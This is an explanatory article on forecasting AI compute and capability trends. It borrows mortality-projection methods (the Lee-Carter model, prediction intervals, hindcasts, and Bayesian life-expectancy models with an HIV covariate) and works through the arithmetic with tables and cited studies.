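# Forecasting AI Compute and Capability When Growth Rates Can Change: Methods from Mortality Projection

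## Trends, shocks and the AI quantities being forecast

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) assume that a quantity that has grown by a roughly steady percentage each year, such as the computing power developers use to train a model, will keep growing at that pace. Demographers have long forecast death rates in the same way. The method works until the pace changes, as it did sharply in southern Africa during the HIV epidemic.

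Life expectancy at birth in Botswana rose from 51.2 years in 1960 to 63.7 in 1984, according to *Life Expectancy at Birth, Total for Botswana*, a World Bank series on FRED. Then HIV spread, and by 2001 life expectancy had dropped to 52.2. In 2002 the government began offering free antiretroviral treatment, which suppresses the virus. *Impact of Health System Inputs on Health Outcome* reports that enrolment rose from 3,500 people that year to 247,856 by the end of 2014. Stoneburner, Korenromp and colleagues (2014) found in *Using Health Surveillance Systems Data to Assess the Impact of AIDS* that the registered death rate among adults aged 15 to 64 fell by 44% between 2003 and 2010. Life expectancy had reached 67.2 by 2019.

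A forecaster in 1984 who extended a straight line through the 1960 and 1984 life expectancies would have projected a rise of 0.52 years per calendar year, reaching 84 in 2023. A forecaster in 2001 who drew the line from the 1984 peak would have projected a fall of 0.68 a year, reaching 37 in 2023. The actual figure for 2023 was 69.2, so the first forecast was about 15 years too high and the second about 32 years too low. A line drawn in 2019 from the 2001 value rises 0.83 a year and misses the 2023 figure by little more than a year, but it reaches 93 by 2050. Much of the rise between 2001 and 2019 came from treatment reaching people who had gone without it, which Godwin and Raftery (2016), in *Bayesian Projection of Life Expectancy Accounting for the HIV/AIDS Epidemic*, describe as a "one-time gain".

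These forecasters erred by assuming that the pace of the period they studied would continue. Their arithmetic was correct, and each line describes its own period fairly well. Finer data from the same period would not have helped.

### Terms for describing a trend

Death rates and computing power tend to change by percentages rather than fixed amounts, so forecasters plot their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as the distance from 100 to 1,000, because equal distances represent equal multiples. A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year appears as a straight line, and its doubling time is one way to state the slope. A quantity that doubles every six months quadruples in a year and grows 1,024-fold in five years.

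The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm of a quantity, and it serves as the estimated growth rate. If a quantity goes from 100 to 200, 800 and then 1,600 in successive years, it doubles once, twice and once. The drift is therefore 1.33 doublings a year, or a factor of about 2.5, and the forecast for next year is about 4,000. The constant-rate assumption is that this drift will stay the same. In the Lee-Carter model, the standard version among demographers, the assumption applies to the logarithms of death rates.

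A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the future value with a stated probability. When a forecaster gives 80% prediction intervals for ten quantities, about eight of the outcomes should fall inside them. If only five do, the intervals are too narrow, even if the central forecasts look good.

A covariate is a measured outside variable that helps to explain changes in the series. It can explain a change in trend only if its own trend changes too. HIV prevalence, the share of people who carry the virus, is therefore a poor covariate on its own for life expectancy in Botswana. *Estimated HIV Trends and Program Effects in Botswana* (Stover, Fidzani and colleagues, 2008) puts adult prevalence at 26% in 2007, and Godwin and Raftery give 24.3% for 2010–2015. Prevalence had hardly moved, yet life expectancy was climbing fast because treatment had changed. Godwin and Raftery therefore built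 their covariate from the share of the population with untreated HIV. If a quarter of the population carries the virus, that share is 25% with no treatment and 5% once four in five carriers receive the drugs.

### Three kinds of shock

A shock is an event that moves a series away from its earlier path, temporarily or permanently. It can be a temporary departure, a one-time change in level, or a rate change, meaning a lasting change in the drift. The table shows the effect of each on a hypothetical quantity that starts at 100 and doubles every year until the shock in year 3.

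| | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 102,400 |
| Temporary departure: half the expected value, for one year | 400 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 102,400 |
| One-time change in level: half the expected value from then on | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 51,200 |
| Rate change: doubling takes two years from then on | 800 | 1,131 | 1,600 | 9,051 |

In year 5, the series with the lower level and the series with the slower growth both stand at 1,600. A forecaster can't tell them apart from that value alone, yet by year 10 they differ by a factor of nearly six. After a change in level, the old forecast stays wrong by a factor of two, equivalent to a one-year delay in this example, whereas after a change in growth rate its error keeps growing.

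The Lee-Carter model projects its time index as a random walk with drift, so the index moves each year by a fixed average step plus a random step that is never undone. Each forecast starts from the latest value, which accounts for a lasting change in level but wrongly carries a temporary dip forward. Forecasts also adjust slowly to a rate change, because the drift is an average over the whole history and a few new years barely shift it.

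It isn't always clear whether a real shock is temporary or permanent. Botswana's life expectancy fell from 67.6 to 63.3 years in 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and was 68.7 a year later, so that shock looks clearly temporary. The effect of HIV is harder to classify. Life expectancy passed its 1984 peak again in 2016, so in that sense the country recovered, but in 2023 it was still about 15 years below the old straight line. Whether that gap is a permanent loss depends on whether the old line would have continued, and there is reason to doubt that it would have, because the yearly gain had already shrunk to a tenth of a year by 1984.

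### Compute and algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Among the quantities in AI forecasts, it is the closest to a physical count. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, reports that the training compute of leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. The measure does not reflect how well developers used those operations, or include the computing a model does after training, when people use it. Sarma and colleagues add that a given amount of compute does not determine how capable a model will be, and that developers often do not disclose the figures.

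Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's needed for the same test score, progress over the year was threefold. Researchers infer this progress by comparing models rather than observing it directly, and their estimate can depend on which level of performance they hold fixed. Unpublished techniques make it hard to forecast.

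Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, so four times the compute with algorithms three times as good makes twelve times the effective compute. On a logarithmic scale the two parts add, so if both grow at constant rates, effective compute does too, and a straight line can be used to forecast it. But if effective compute slows, forecasters can't tell from the total alone which part has slowed. Multiplying the two parts is also valid only if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small training runs and large ones.

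### The time horizon

AI capability has no natural unit. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures it with a time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that an AI system finishes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, from picking out a file in a few seconds to software work of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts (for attempts of one hour and four hours, that is two hours). The team then ran each AI system about eight times on each task, marked every run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve for each system:

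p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%. The bracket is zero when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. If h is 60 minutes and β is 0.7, with logarithms to base 2, the system has a 33% chance of success on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute one, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of real systems were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

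METR has since enlarged the suite. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 228 tasks in the new version: 157 from a software benchmark called HCAST, five research-engineering problems, and 66 actions that take under a minute. When it made the change, METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. A trend line that goes back to 2019 therefore combines measurements from the old and new suites.

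METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. People often misread it as the time an AI can work unattended. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The horizon also depends on which humans are timed. On a small set of METR's own code fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, a gap of two to four doublings. This matters less for a growth forecast, because an error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. For this reason, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single model's horizon.

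The difficulty of measuring performance on long tasks is a more serious problem. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the latest update it lists is from May 2026, so the series gives little evidence about growth since then.

The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that task difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On such a scale, steady improvement in ability would look like a burst of growth followed by a slowdown, and a forecaster could mistake that for two rate changes.

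The problem mostly does not affect METR's published series, apparently by luck. METR's curves do not reflect the flat stretch, and the resulting horizons match Nguyen and Fithian's separate estimates of ability almost perfectly once the two are on the same scale. So the trend is a reasonable guide to ability on these tasks, even where the horizon values in minutes are doubtful. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the same regularity from longer tasks that METR has not yet built.

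### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI measures capability without using how long tasks take people. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one score. The main obstacle is that models soon score close to 100% on any one test, after which their scores no longer show which model is better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for linking old tests to new ones through the models that have taken both, much as an examiner can compare two exams if some pupils sat both.

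The formula resembles METR's. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α × (C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second, and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Epoch AI estimates every C, D and α together from the scores alone, without release dates or compute, so a steady rise over time is a finding, not an assumption of the method.

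The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has an arbitrary scale. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is therefore 15% more capable. The index already behaves like a logarithm. When it launched, according to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. A constant-rate forecast of the ECI therefore extends a straight line through the index itself, not its logarithm.

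The ECI is a single number, so it doesn't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Developers can also train with particular benchmarks in mind, which inflates the index. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that the ECI takes a model's best score on each benchmark across settings, such as how long the model may think. The index therefore reflects a model's best performance more than its performance in ordinary use.

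### Can a measured cause help?

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line to the point where AI could handle a month of human work (167 hours) and got mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. That interval accounts for noise from the choice of tasks, runs and models, but not for a change in the trend or the possibility that the tasks resemble real work poorly. The team attributed most of its uncertainty to those last two. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, draws similar lines from 2019 and from 2023 and resamples the models 10,000 times. Both papers honestly present their dates as conditional on the trend continuing, but a reader who treats such a range as a full prediction interval will be overconfident.

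When does a constant-rate forecast of AI compute or capability mislead, and can adding a measured cause correct it? Adding untreated HIV improved forecasts of life expectancy. The AI problem is similar only in structure. Both involve a series with a fairly steady past and an outside cause that can be measured, and in both the cause must be forecast along with the series. The AI data are more limited, however. Godwin and Raftery could learn the effect of HIV from 40 countries with epidemics, whereas AI has only one frontier, with one history to learn from.

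Nobody seems to have published an AI forecast in the form of the HIV model yet, though the evidence is thin. Sarma and colleagues describe none in their review of expert surveys, prediction markets, compute-based models and trend extrapolation, but the review is not systematic and may have missed one. Compute-based models come closest because they project a measurable input, but the best known of them assumes the link from compute to general intelligence instead of estimating it from past changes.

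## Fit a constant-rate baseline and its uncertainty

To test whether a measured cause improves a forecast, a forecaster needs a constant-rate baseline for comparison. The baseline's central path is easy to compute, but the interval around it can easily come out too narrow. Demographers have estimated both for decades using a model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992.

### The Lee-Carter model

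Lee and Carter started from a table of death rates with a row for each age group and a column for each year. Their model is

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + error

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a(x) is the average of its logarithm over all the years. The index k(t) tracks the general level of mortality, and b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to changes in k(t). Suppose b is 0.10 for small children and 0.05 for people in their sixties. If k falls by 0.365 in a year, the death rate drops by 3.6% for the children and 1.8% for the older group.

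To fit the model, the forecaster averages each row to get a(x) and subtracts it, which leaves a table of departures from the average. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, then finds the b's and k's whose products come closest to that table. Doubling every b and halving every k would leave the products unchanged, so Lee and Carter fixed the scale by making the b's sum to 1. They also made the k's sum to 0, and they adjusted each year's k until the model matched that year's total deaths. They then projected k as a random walk with drift and put the projected values back into the formula, holding a and b fixed.

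For the United States, the drift in k was −0.365 a year and the yearly standard deviation was 0.652, according to *The Lee-Carter Model* (2017), a university course handout that reproduces the calculation. Starting from −11.05 in 1989, k would reach −33.3 in 2050, which corresponds to a life expectancy of 84.3 years, with a 95% interval from 80.7 to 87.7. The US Social Security Administration forecast 80.2 years for 2050.

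The drift is the last value of k minus the first, divided by the number of steps, because everything in between cancels. The central forecast is therefore a straight line through two points, as Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*, emphasise. They also proved that the whole model is a special case of a random walk with drift. Subtracting one year's equation from the next gives

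yearly change at age x = b(x) × drift + b(x) × shock to k + change in the error

Each age group thus has its own constant drift. *Deterministic and stochastic trends in the Lee-Carter mortality model* (Callot, Haldrup and Kallestrup Lamb, 2014) also describes this simplification. The model's distinguishing feature is its restriction on shocks, which either move all ages together, in proportion to their usual rates of decline, or hit each age separately. Girosi and King showed that if real shocks follow some other pattern, Lee-Carter estimates of the drift are generally biased, while a plain random walk fitted to each age group still gets the drift right on average.

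A single AI series such as training compute has no age groups, so a and b drop out and only the random walk with drift remains. The Epoch Capabilities Index closely resembles the full model. Undoing the logistic function in Epoch AI's formula leaves −αD + αC, which is a fixed term for each benchmark plus the benchmark's sensitivity multiplied by a common index. This has the same form as a(x) + b(x)k(t), which is why both indices, C and k(t), have an arbitrary scale.

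Both also assume that one index is enough. Girosi and King found that one index accounts for 93% of the variation in US men's death rates from all causes, but only 57% in Iceland and 37% for homicide deaths among Swedish men. The ECI is also unlikely to do equally well for every kind of benchmark.

Separate constant rates also lead to odd results if a forecaster extends them far enough. In Girosi and King's long-range forecast for men in New Zealand, 20-year-olds eventually die at a higher rate than 40-year-olds. AI forecasts can fail in a similar way. A cost that starts at 0.1% of an economy and doubles every year would exceed the whole economy in ten years if the economy did not grow.

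### Leaving out the 1918 influenza

The American index behaves like a random walk with drift except in 1918, when influenza killed far more people than in any other year in the record. Lee and Carter handled that year with a dummy variable, which equals 1 in 1918 and 0 in every other year and so accounts for that year's deviation from the pattern.

An epidemic barely affects the drift, because it produces a big step up and then a big step down, and the two cancel in the average. But both steps increase the standard deviation. A hypothetical one-year spike of 5 units in a record of 89 yearly steps would raise the standard deviation from 0.65 to 0.99 and make every interval about 50% wider.

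Leaving 1918 out is reasonable because shocks in a random walk are permanent, and the epidemic's effect was mostly temporary. But the resulting intervals leave out the risk of another such pandemic. The model's ordinary shocks can't account for that risk because, as Girosi and King point out, they average zero, whereas epidemics only raise death rates. An AI forecaster who removes an unusual year from the data likewise narrows the interval, and would need a model of sudden jumps to restore the missing risk.

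Liu and Yu (2011), in *Assessing and extending the Lee-Carter model for long-term mortality prediction*, tried keeping the extreme years and estimating the drift from the median yearly change instead of the mean. They simulated death rates in which 5% of the shocks came from a distribution five times as wide as the rest. The median gave smaller errors than the mean, and its intervals had better coverage even though they were usually narrower. Without the rare shocks, the mean gave smaller errors. The median looks riskier for AI, where an unusual year may bring a lasting gain, because ignoring such a gain would understate growth.

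### Steady on one scale, uneven on another

Death rates that fall by a steady percentage do not produce steady gains in life expectancy. If 20% of a population die at birth and everyone else lives to 70, life expectancy is 56 years. Halving infant deaths three times raises it to 63, then 66.5, then 68.25, for gains of 7, 3.5 and 1.75 years. A Lee-Carter forecaster would therefore have drawn straight lines through the logarithms of Botswana's death rates, not through its life expectancy.

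Benchmark scores behave similarly. On the steeper of the two benchmarks in Epoch AI's example, raising the ECI from 140 to 150 adds about 47 percentage points to the expected score, but raising it from 150 to 160 adds only about 23. A forecaster looking only at scores would see a slowdown even though the index had risen steadily. The forecaster therefore has to choose the scale on which growth is assumed to be constant before estimating a rate.

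### Deriving the interval

Let σ be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, T the number of yearly steps in the record and h the number of years ahead. The actual value in h years will be today's value, plus h times the true drift, plus h new shocks. The forecast is today's value plus h times the estimated drift. Subtracting one from the other gives

forecast error = h × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of h future shocks

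If the shocks are independent, their variances add, so the sum has a variance of σ²h. The estimated drift is an average of T steps and has a variance of σ²/T. Multiplying the drift by h multiplies its variance by h², which gives σ²h²/T. The error in the drift comes from past shocks, which are independent of future ones, so the two variances also add:

variance = σ²(h + h²/T)

The h term comes from future shocks, and the h²/T term comes from not knowing the true growth rate. The two terms are equal when h equals T, so uncertainty about the growth rate is the larger term for any forecast that reaches further ahead than the record goes back.

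Forecasters sometimes leave out the uncertainty in the drift. The handout's interval for American life expectancy in 2050 omits it, giving k a standard deviation of 5.09. Including the drift uncertainty, estimated from the 89 yearly steps between 1900 and 1989, raises the standard deviation by 30%, to 6.6.

Liu and Yu measured the effect of this omission by simulating 10,000 histories that followed the Lee-Carter model exactly. They fitted the model to 40 years of each history and compared its forecasts with the years that followed. Without drift uncertainty, the 95% intervals for life expectancy covered 93% of outcomes at short horizons but only about 75% at 60 years. The formula implies a similar drop, to about 78%. When they included drift uncertainty, coverage stayed close to 95%. The growth rate never changed in these simulations, so the whole shortfall came from treating an estimated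 rate as known.

### An AI baseline with six yearly steps

Suppose an AI quantity has grown about 2,300-fold in six years. That is 11.16 doublings, so the drift is 1.86 doublings a year, or one doubling every six and a half months. Suppose also that the yearly steps have a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings.

Two years ahead, the variance is 0.49 × (2 + 4/6) = 1.31. The standard deviation is 1.14, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±2.2 doublings. The central forecast is a 13-fold increase, with an interval from about 3-fold to 62-fold. Ten years ahead, the variance is 0.49 × (10 + 100/6) = 13.07 and the interval is ±7.1 doublings, or roughly 2,900-fold to 54 million-fold. Ignoring drift uncertainty would narrow this interval to ±4.3 doublings and reduce its true coverage to 77%.

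Now suppose that the growth rate rises by 50% right after the forecast, to 2.79 doublings a year. The new path pulls away from the old one by 0.93 doublings a year, and it reaches the edge of the interval when

0.93h = 1.96 × 0.7 × √(h + h²/6)

The solution is h = 3.4, so the new path leaves the interval after about three and a half years. By then the quantity is nine times the central forecast. Random shocks would make some series leave the interval earlier and others later.

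A rise of less than 30% in the growth rate might never show up as a departure from this interval, because at long horizons the interval's edge moves away from the central path by 0.56 doublings a year. The interval is this wide only because six steps give an imprecise estimate of the past rate, and it makes no allowance for a future change. With 40 steps and the same standard deviation, the 30% threshold would fall to 12%. This narrowing is appropriate if the rate is constant, but it makes the interval overconfident if the rate changes.

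The end points matter a great deal in a short record. If a measurement error makes the latest value 0.5 doublings too high, the estimated drift is 0.08 doublings a year too high, and the ten-year forecast is 1.3 doublings too high. This is a concern for METR's time horizons because its tasks measure the latest models least accurately.

### How mortality forecasts turned out

Lee and Miller (2001), in *Evaluating the performance of the lee-carter method for forecasting mortality*, checked forecasts against later American data. A model fitted to 1900–1989 gave biased forecasts for 1990–1997, mainly because its fitted death rates for 1989 did not match the actual ones. This mismatch put life expectancy off by 0.6 years at the start of the forecast. To correct this, they started from the latest actual rates. They also dropped the data from before 1950, because death rates had fallen in a different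 pattern across ages in those years.

*Lee-Carter mortality forecasting* (Booth, Hyndman and colleagues, 2006) fitted five versions of the method to data up to 1985 for men and women in ten developed countries, then compared the forecasts for 1986–2000 with the outcomes. The original version, which used the longest records, had an average absolute error of 0.38 in the log death rates, or a factor of about 1.5 in the rates themselves. With a much shorter fitting period, chosen so that k was close to a straight line, the error could be as low as 0.15, or a factor of 1.17.

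But the five versions did not differ significantly in accuracy when forecasting life expectancy. Errors at different ages partly cancel when demographers combine death rates into one number, and Booth and colleagues attribute the finer differences largely to luck. An accurate forecast of a summary measure is therefore weak evidence that the underlying model is right.

The advantage of short fitting periods suggests that rates of decline change. Earlier work by Booth and two co-authors found that a constant decline did not fit Australian data for 1907–1999, and Booth and colleagues judge the random walk with drift "in general a poor model" for k because its slope cannot change. Yet *Thirty years on* (Basellini, Camarda and Booth, 2023), a review of the method, describes k as "almost invariably linear". These judgements can be partly reconciled, since many forecasters now fit only the decades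 after 1950. But if a forecaster chooses a period because k is linear in it, that linearity is not evidence that the rate will hold.

The assumption of a constant rate has also failed recently. *Future Life Expectancies in Ireland* (Naqvi and Whelan, 2019) reports that improvement in Irish death rates slowed markedly after 2011 and that death rates above age 90 rose. *Mortality and life expectancy forecast for (comparatively) high mortality countries* (Rabbi and Mazzuco, 2018) tested seven Lee-Carter variants and the United Nations' Bayesian model on nine countries in Central and Eastern Europe, and found that the models did worse there than in countries with low mortality.

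The intervals have a mixed record. *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* (2008), a working paper from the US Social Security Administration, compares forecasts for 16 industrialised countries with what happened after 1980, up to 25 years ahead. The 95% intervals for life expectancy tended to be too wide, while those from the same fitted models for death rates at the oldest ages were seriously too narrow.

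### Hindcasts across 53 technologies

Technology costs are a closer match for AI than death rates, because some of them fall very fast. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) gathered cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved at a statistically significant rate, including transistors, solar panels and Japanese beer. They ran hindcasts from every possible starting year, estimating the drift from the five latest yearly changes and forecasting up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so they could pool the results.

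The errors grew with the horizon much as h + h²/T predicts. But the mean squared errors were about twice as large as a simple random walk implied. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelated noise, meaning that a good or bad year tends to spill over into the next:

yearly change = drift + v(t) + θv(t−1)

Here v(t) is this year's new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. With θ = 0.63, a shock that lowers the log cost by 1 this year lowers it by another 0.63 next year. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, the forecast variance becomes

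variance = K²/(1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(T − 1)/T + θ²)(h + h²/T) − 2θ]

When θ is zero, this reduces to the earlier formula. A value of 0.63 matched the errors well at nearly every horizon.

That match is less impressive than it sounds, because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to fit the errors. A weighted average of the values estimated from the individual series was only 0.25. Several of the series contain clear changes in trend, which the model ignores, and the higher value may partly compensate for them. If so, it would still widen the intervals by about the right amount on average, but it wouldn't help a forecaster predict a particular change.

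The choice of technologies may also make the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies, including nuclear power, because their full records showed no clear improvement. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to exclude. Even among the 53 they kept, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast, although the bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead.

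They also corrected for the standard deviation being an estimate, which means the multiplier should come from Student's t distribution rather than the normal. This matters most for short records. With six steps, the multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96. The table shows the AI example as each correction is added. The last row is approximate because the formula with θ is less accurate for short records.

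| What the 95% interval allows for | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | When a 50% faster path leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly shocks only | ±1.9 doublings | ±3.1 | ±4.3 | 2.2 years |
| Also the uncertain drift | ±2.2 | ±4.2 | ±7.1 | 3.4 years |
| Also the uncertain standard deviation | ±2.9 | ±5.4 | ±9.3 | 10 years |
| Also autocorrelated shocks (θ = 0.63) | ±3.5 | ±7.0 | ±12.2 | Never |

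With every correction in place, a 50% acceleration would never take the path outside the interval. But the top of the ten-year interval is then about 20 million times the bottom, which is too wide to plan with. This is the main reason to look for a covariate. If a measured cause explains some of the past variation, we can use it to narrow the interval without assuming that the growth rate is known.

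The standard deviation of 0.7 may be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also do so more erratically. Their two fitted curves imply a yearly standard deviation of about 0.9 or 1.4 doublings for something that improves by 1.86 doublings a year. Both figures are extrapolations, since the fastest-improving technology in their data, DNA sequencing, improved by 1.2 doublings a year. They also come from data on costs rather than compute or capability. Still, if an AI series looks much smoother than these figures imply, a few unusually steady years may have made the interval too narrow.

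Farmer and Lafond's errors shrank as they lengthened the fitting window from 4 years to 16. This is consistent with the mortality results, because the short fitting periods that worked well for Booth and colleagues ran from 9 to 23 years. Both studies favour something like one or two decades of data. Liu and Yu also warn against very short windows, because a line that fits ten years closely may forecast badly. An AI forecaster with six yearly steps has less data than any of these researchers recommend, and should use every year available unless there is good evidence that the growth rate has changed.

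Many AI forecasters fit a regression line to the logarithms, which treats every departure from the line as temporary, whereas a random walk treats departures as permanent. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short horizons. Its intervals also widen with time, as they should, whereas the scatter around a regression line stays the same however far ahead the line extends.

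## Add a measured cause: the HIV model

To forecast life expectancy in a country with an HIV epidemic, a demographer needs to know how fast it would rise without the epidemic and how much untreated HIV changes that. Raftery, Chunn and colleagues (2013) addressed the first part in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries*. They wanted forecasts for the whole world up to 2100, and the Lee-Carter model did not suit them because only 39% of countries had good death registration and because, they argued, death rates do not keep falling at a constant rate for more than a few decades.

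### A growth rate that depends on the level

Raftery and colleagues forecast life expectancy directly, in five-year steps:

life expectancy next period = life expectancy now + g(life expectancy now) + random shock

Here g is the expected five-year gain. This is still a random walk with drift, but the drift now changes with the level the country has reached. Countries with very low life expectancy gain slowly at first, as hygiene and nutrition improve. Gains speed up when fewer children die of infections, then slow again once most deaths come from heart disease, cancer and other illnesses of later life. A double logistic curve has this shape because it adds a rising S-curve to a falling one:

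g(L) = k / (1 + exp(−4.4(L − Δ1 − 0.5Δ2)/Δ2)) + (z − k) / (1 + exp(−4.4(L − Δ1 − Δ2 − Δ3 − 0.5Δ4)/Δ4))

L is current life expectancy, k is roughly the largest five-year gain, and z is the gain that remains once life expectancy is very high. The four Δs set where the curve rises and falls.

The master's thesis *Probabilistic Population Projection for Countries with Generalized HIV/AIDS Epidemics* (He, 2014) lists average values for countries without large HIV epidemics: 12.3, 41.0, 5.6 and 17.6 for the Δs, 3.77 for k and 0.62 for z. At a life expectancy of 50, the first term is 3.26 and the second is −0.04, so the expected gain is 3.2 years. The same calculation at other life expectancies gives the following.

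| Life expectancy now | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain over five years | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Distant forecasts depend most on the long-run gain z, which the data constrain least. Raftery and colleagues capped it at 1.15 years per period for men, based on how fast the world's highest male life expectancy had risen since the mid-nineteenth century. Godwin and Raftery's later HIV model capped it at 0.653 years for women, based on gains in the maximum age at death. For a country already on the flat part of the curve, the difference between those caps adds up to more than eight years of life expectancy by 2100.

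The slowdown itself has better support, because some countries had reached 75 while others were still at 50. A forecaster who suspects that AI progress will slow beyond some level of capability has no system past that level to learn from.

### Learning one country's curve from the others

Before this work, UN analysts picked one of five ready-made curves for each country. Raftery and colleagues gave each country its own six parameters and estimated them with a Bayesian hierarchical model, in which the parameters of all countries come from a common world distribution. The model estimates the centre and spread of that distribution along with each country's parameters.

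As a simplified example, suppose the largest five-year gain averages 3 years across countries, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The estimate from one country's own record is 4 years, with a standard error of 1. The weight on its own record is 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2, so the combined estimate is 3.2. If the standard error were 0.25, the weight would be 0.8 and the combined estimate 3.8. A country's estimate therefore stays closer to the world average when its record is short or noisy.

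The model is fitted with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces many plausible sets of parameters instead of a single best one. A forecaster draws a set, projects it to 2100 with random shocks, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the projections includes uncertainty about the growth curve, which some Lee-Carter forecasters leave out.

A hindcast for 158 countries fitted the model to data from 1950–1995 and tested it on 1995–2005. The mean error for men was 1.07 years, compared with 1.86 for the UN's existing method, and the 95% intervals contained 92% of outcomes. They contained the outcome even in Latvia, where male life expectancy had fallen by 3.8 years around the collapse of the Soviet Union, but the intervals there were wide enough to include fifty years without improvement.

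But Raftery and colleagues had left out the countries with generalised HIV epidemics, in which the virus has spread through the general population. When they added 21 countries with prevalence below 4%, the model's performance barely changed, though the larger epidemics needed a different model.

### Adding untreated HIV

Godwin and Raftery brought those countries back in and added one term:

gain from period t to t+1 = g(L) + β × (U(t) − U(t−1)) + random shock

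U is the percentage of the population with untreated HIV. It is zero for countries without a generalised epidemic, so their forecasts hardly change. For the other 40 countries, g is now the gain expected if there were no epidemic.

The coefficient β is the same everywhere. Its estimate is −0.64 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so each percentage point of the population that moves out of untreated HIV adds about 0.64 years to life expectancy. The prior for β was centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.83, so the negative sign came from the data.

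In a hypothetical country, HIV prevalence stays at 25%. Treatment coverage is 20% in period 1, 70% in period 2 and 90% after that, and women's life expectancy in period 2 is 50. Untreated HIV falls from 20% to 7.5% between the first two periods, and multiplying this change of −12.5 points by −0.64 gives 8.0 years. The curve adds 3.2 years, so the forecast for period 3 is 61.2. Without the HIV term, it would be 53.2.

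| Period | Untreated HIV | Gain from the curve | Gain from treatment | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | | | |
| 2 | 7.5% | | | 50 (observed) |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.2 | 8.0 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 2.5% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 67.5 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.1 | 0 | 69.6 |

The gains shrink from 11.2 years to 6.3 and then 2.1. A forecaster who assumed the first gain would repeat would expect a life expectancy of about 84 in period 5, some 14 years too high if the model is right. Given the 95% range for β, the 8.0 years could be anywhere between 3.8 and 12.2.

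Godwin and Raftery used the change in untreated HIV because it predicted gains better than the alternatives they tried. An earlier model by He used the level of untreated HIV, with a coefficient of −0.28. Suppose untreated HIV rises from zero to 10% and stays there. In Godwin and Raftery's model, life expectancy drops once, by 6.4 years relative to its old path, and then resumes its growth. In He's model, the growth rate itself falls, because the epidemic takes 2.8 years off every five-year gain for as long as it lasts. The loss reaches 11.2 years after two decades.

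For HIV, the change in the untreated share seems a better choice than its level. If the share is steady, the epidemic should kill at a fairly steady rate, which would hold life expectancy down without lowering it further. An AI forecaster who adds a covariate also has to choose between change and level, and the right choice may depend on the cause. For example, if higher research spending permanently speeds up progress, the level of spending belongs in the equation for growth.

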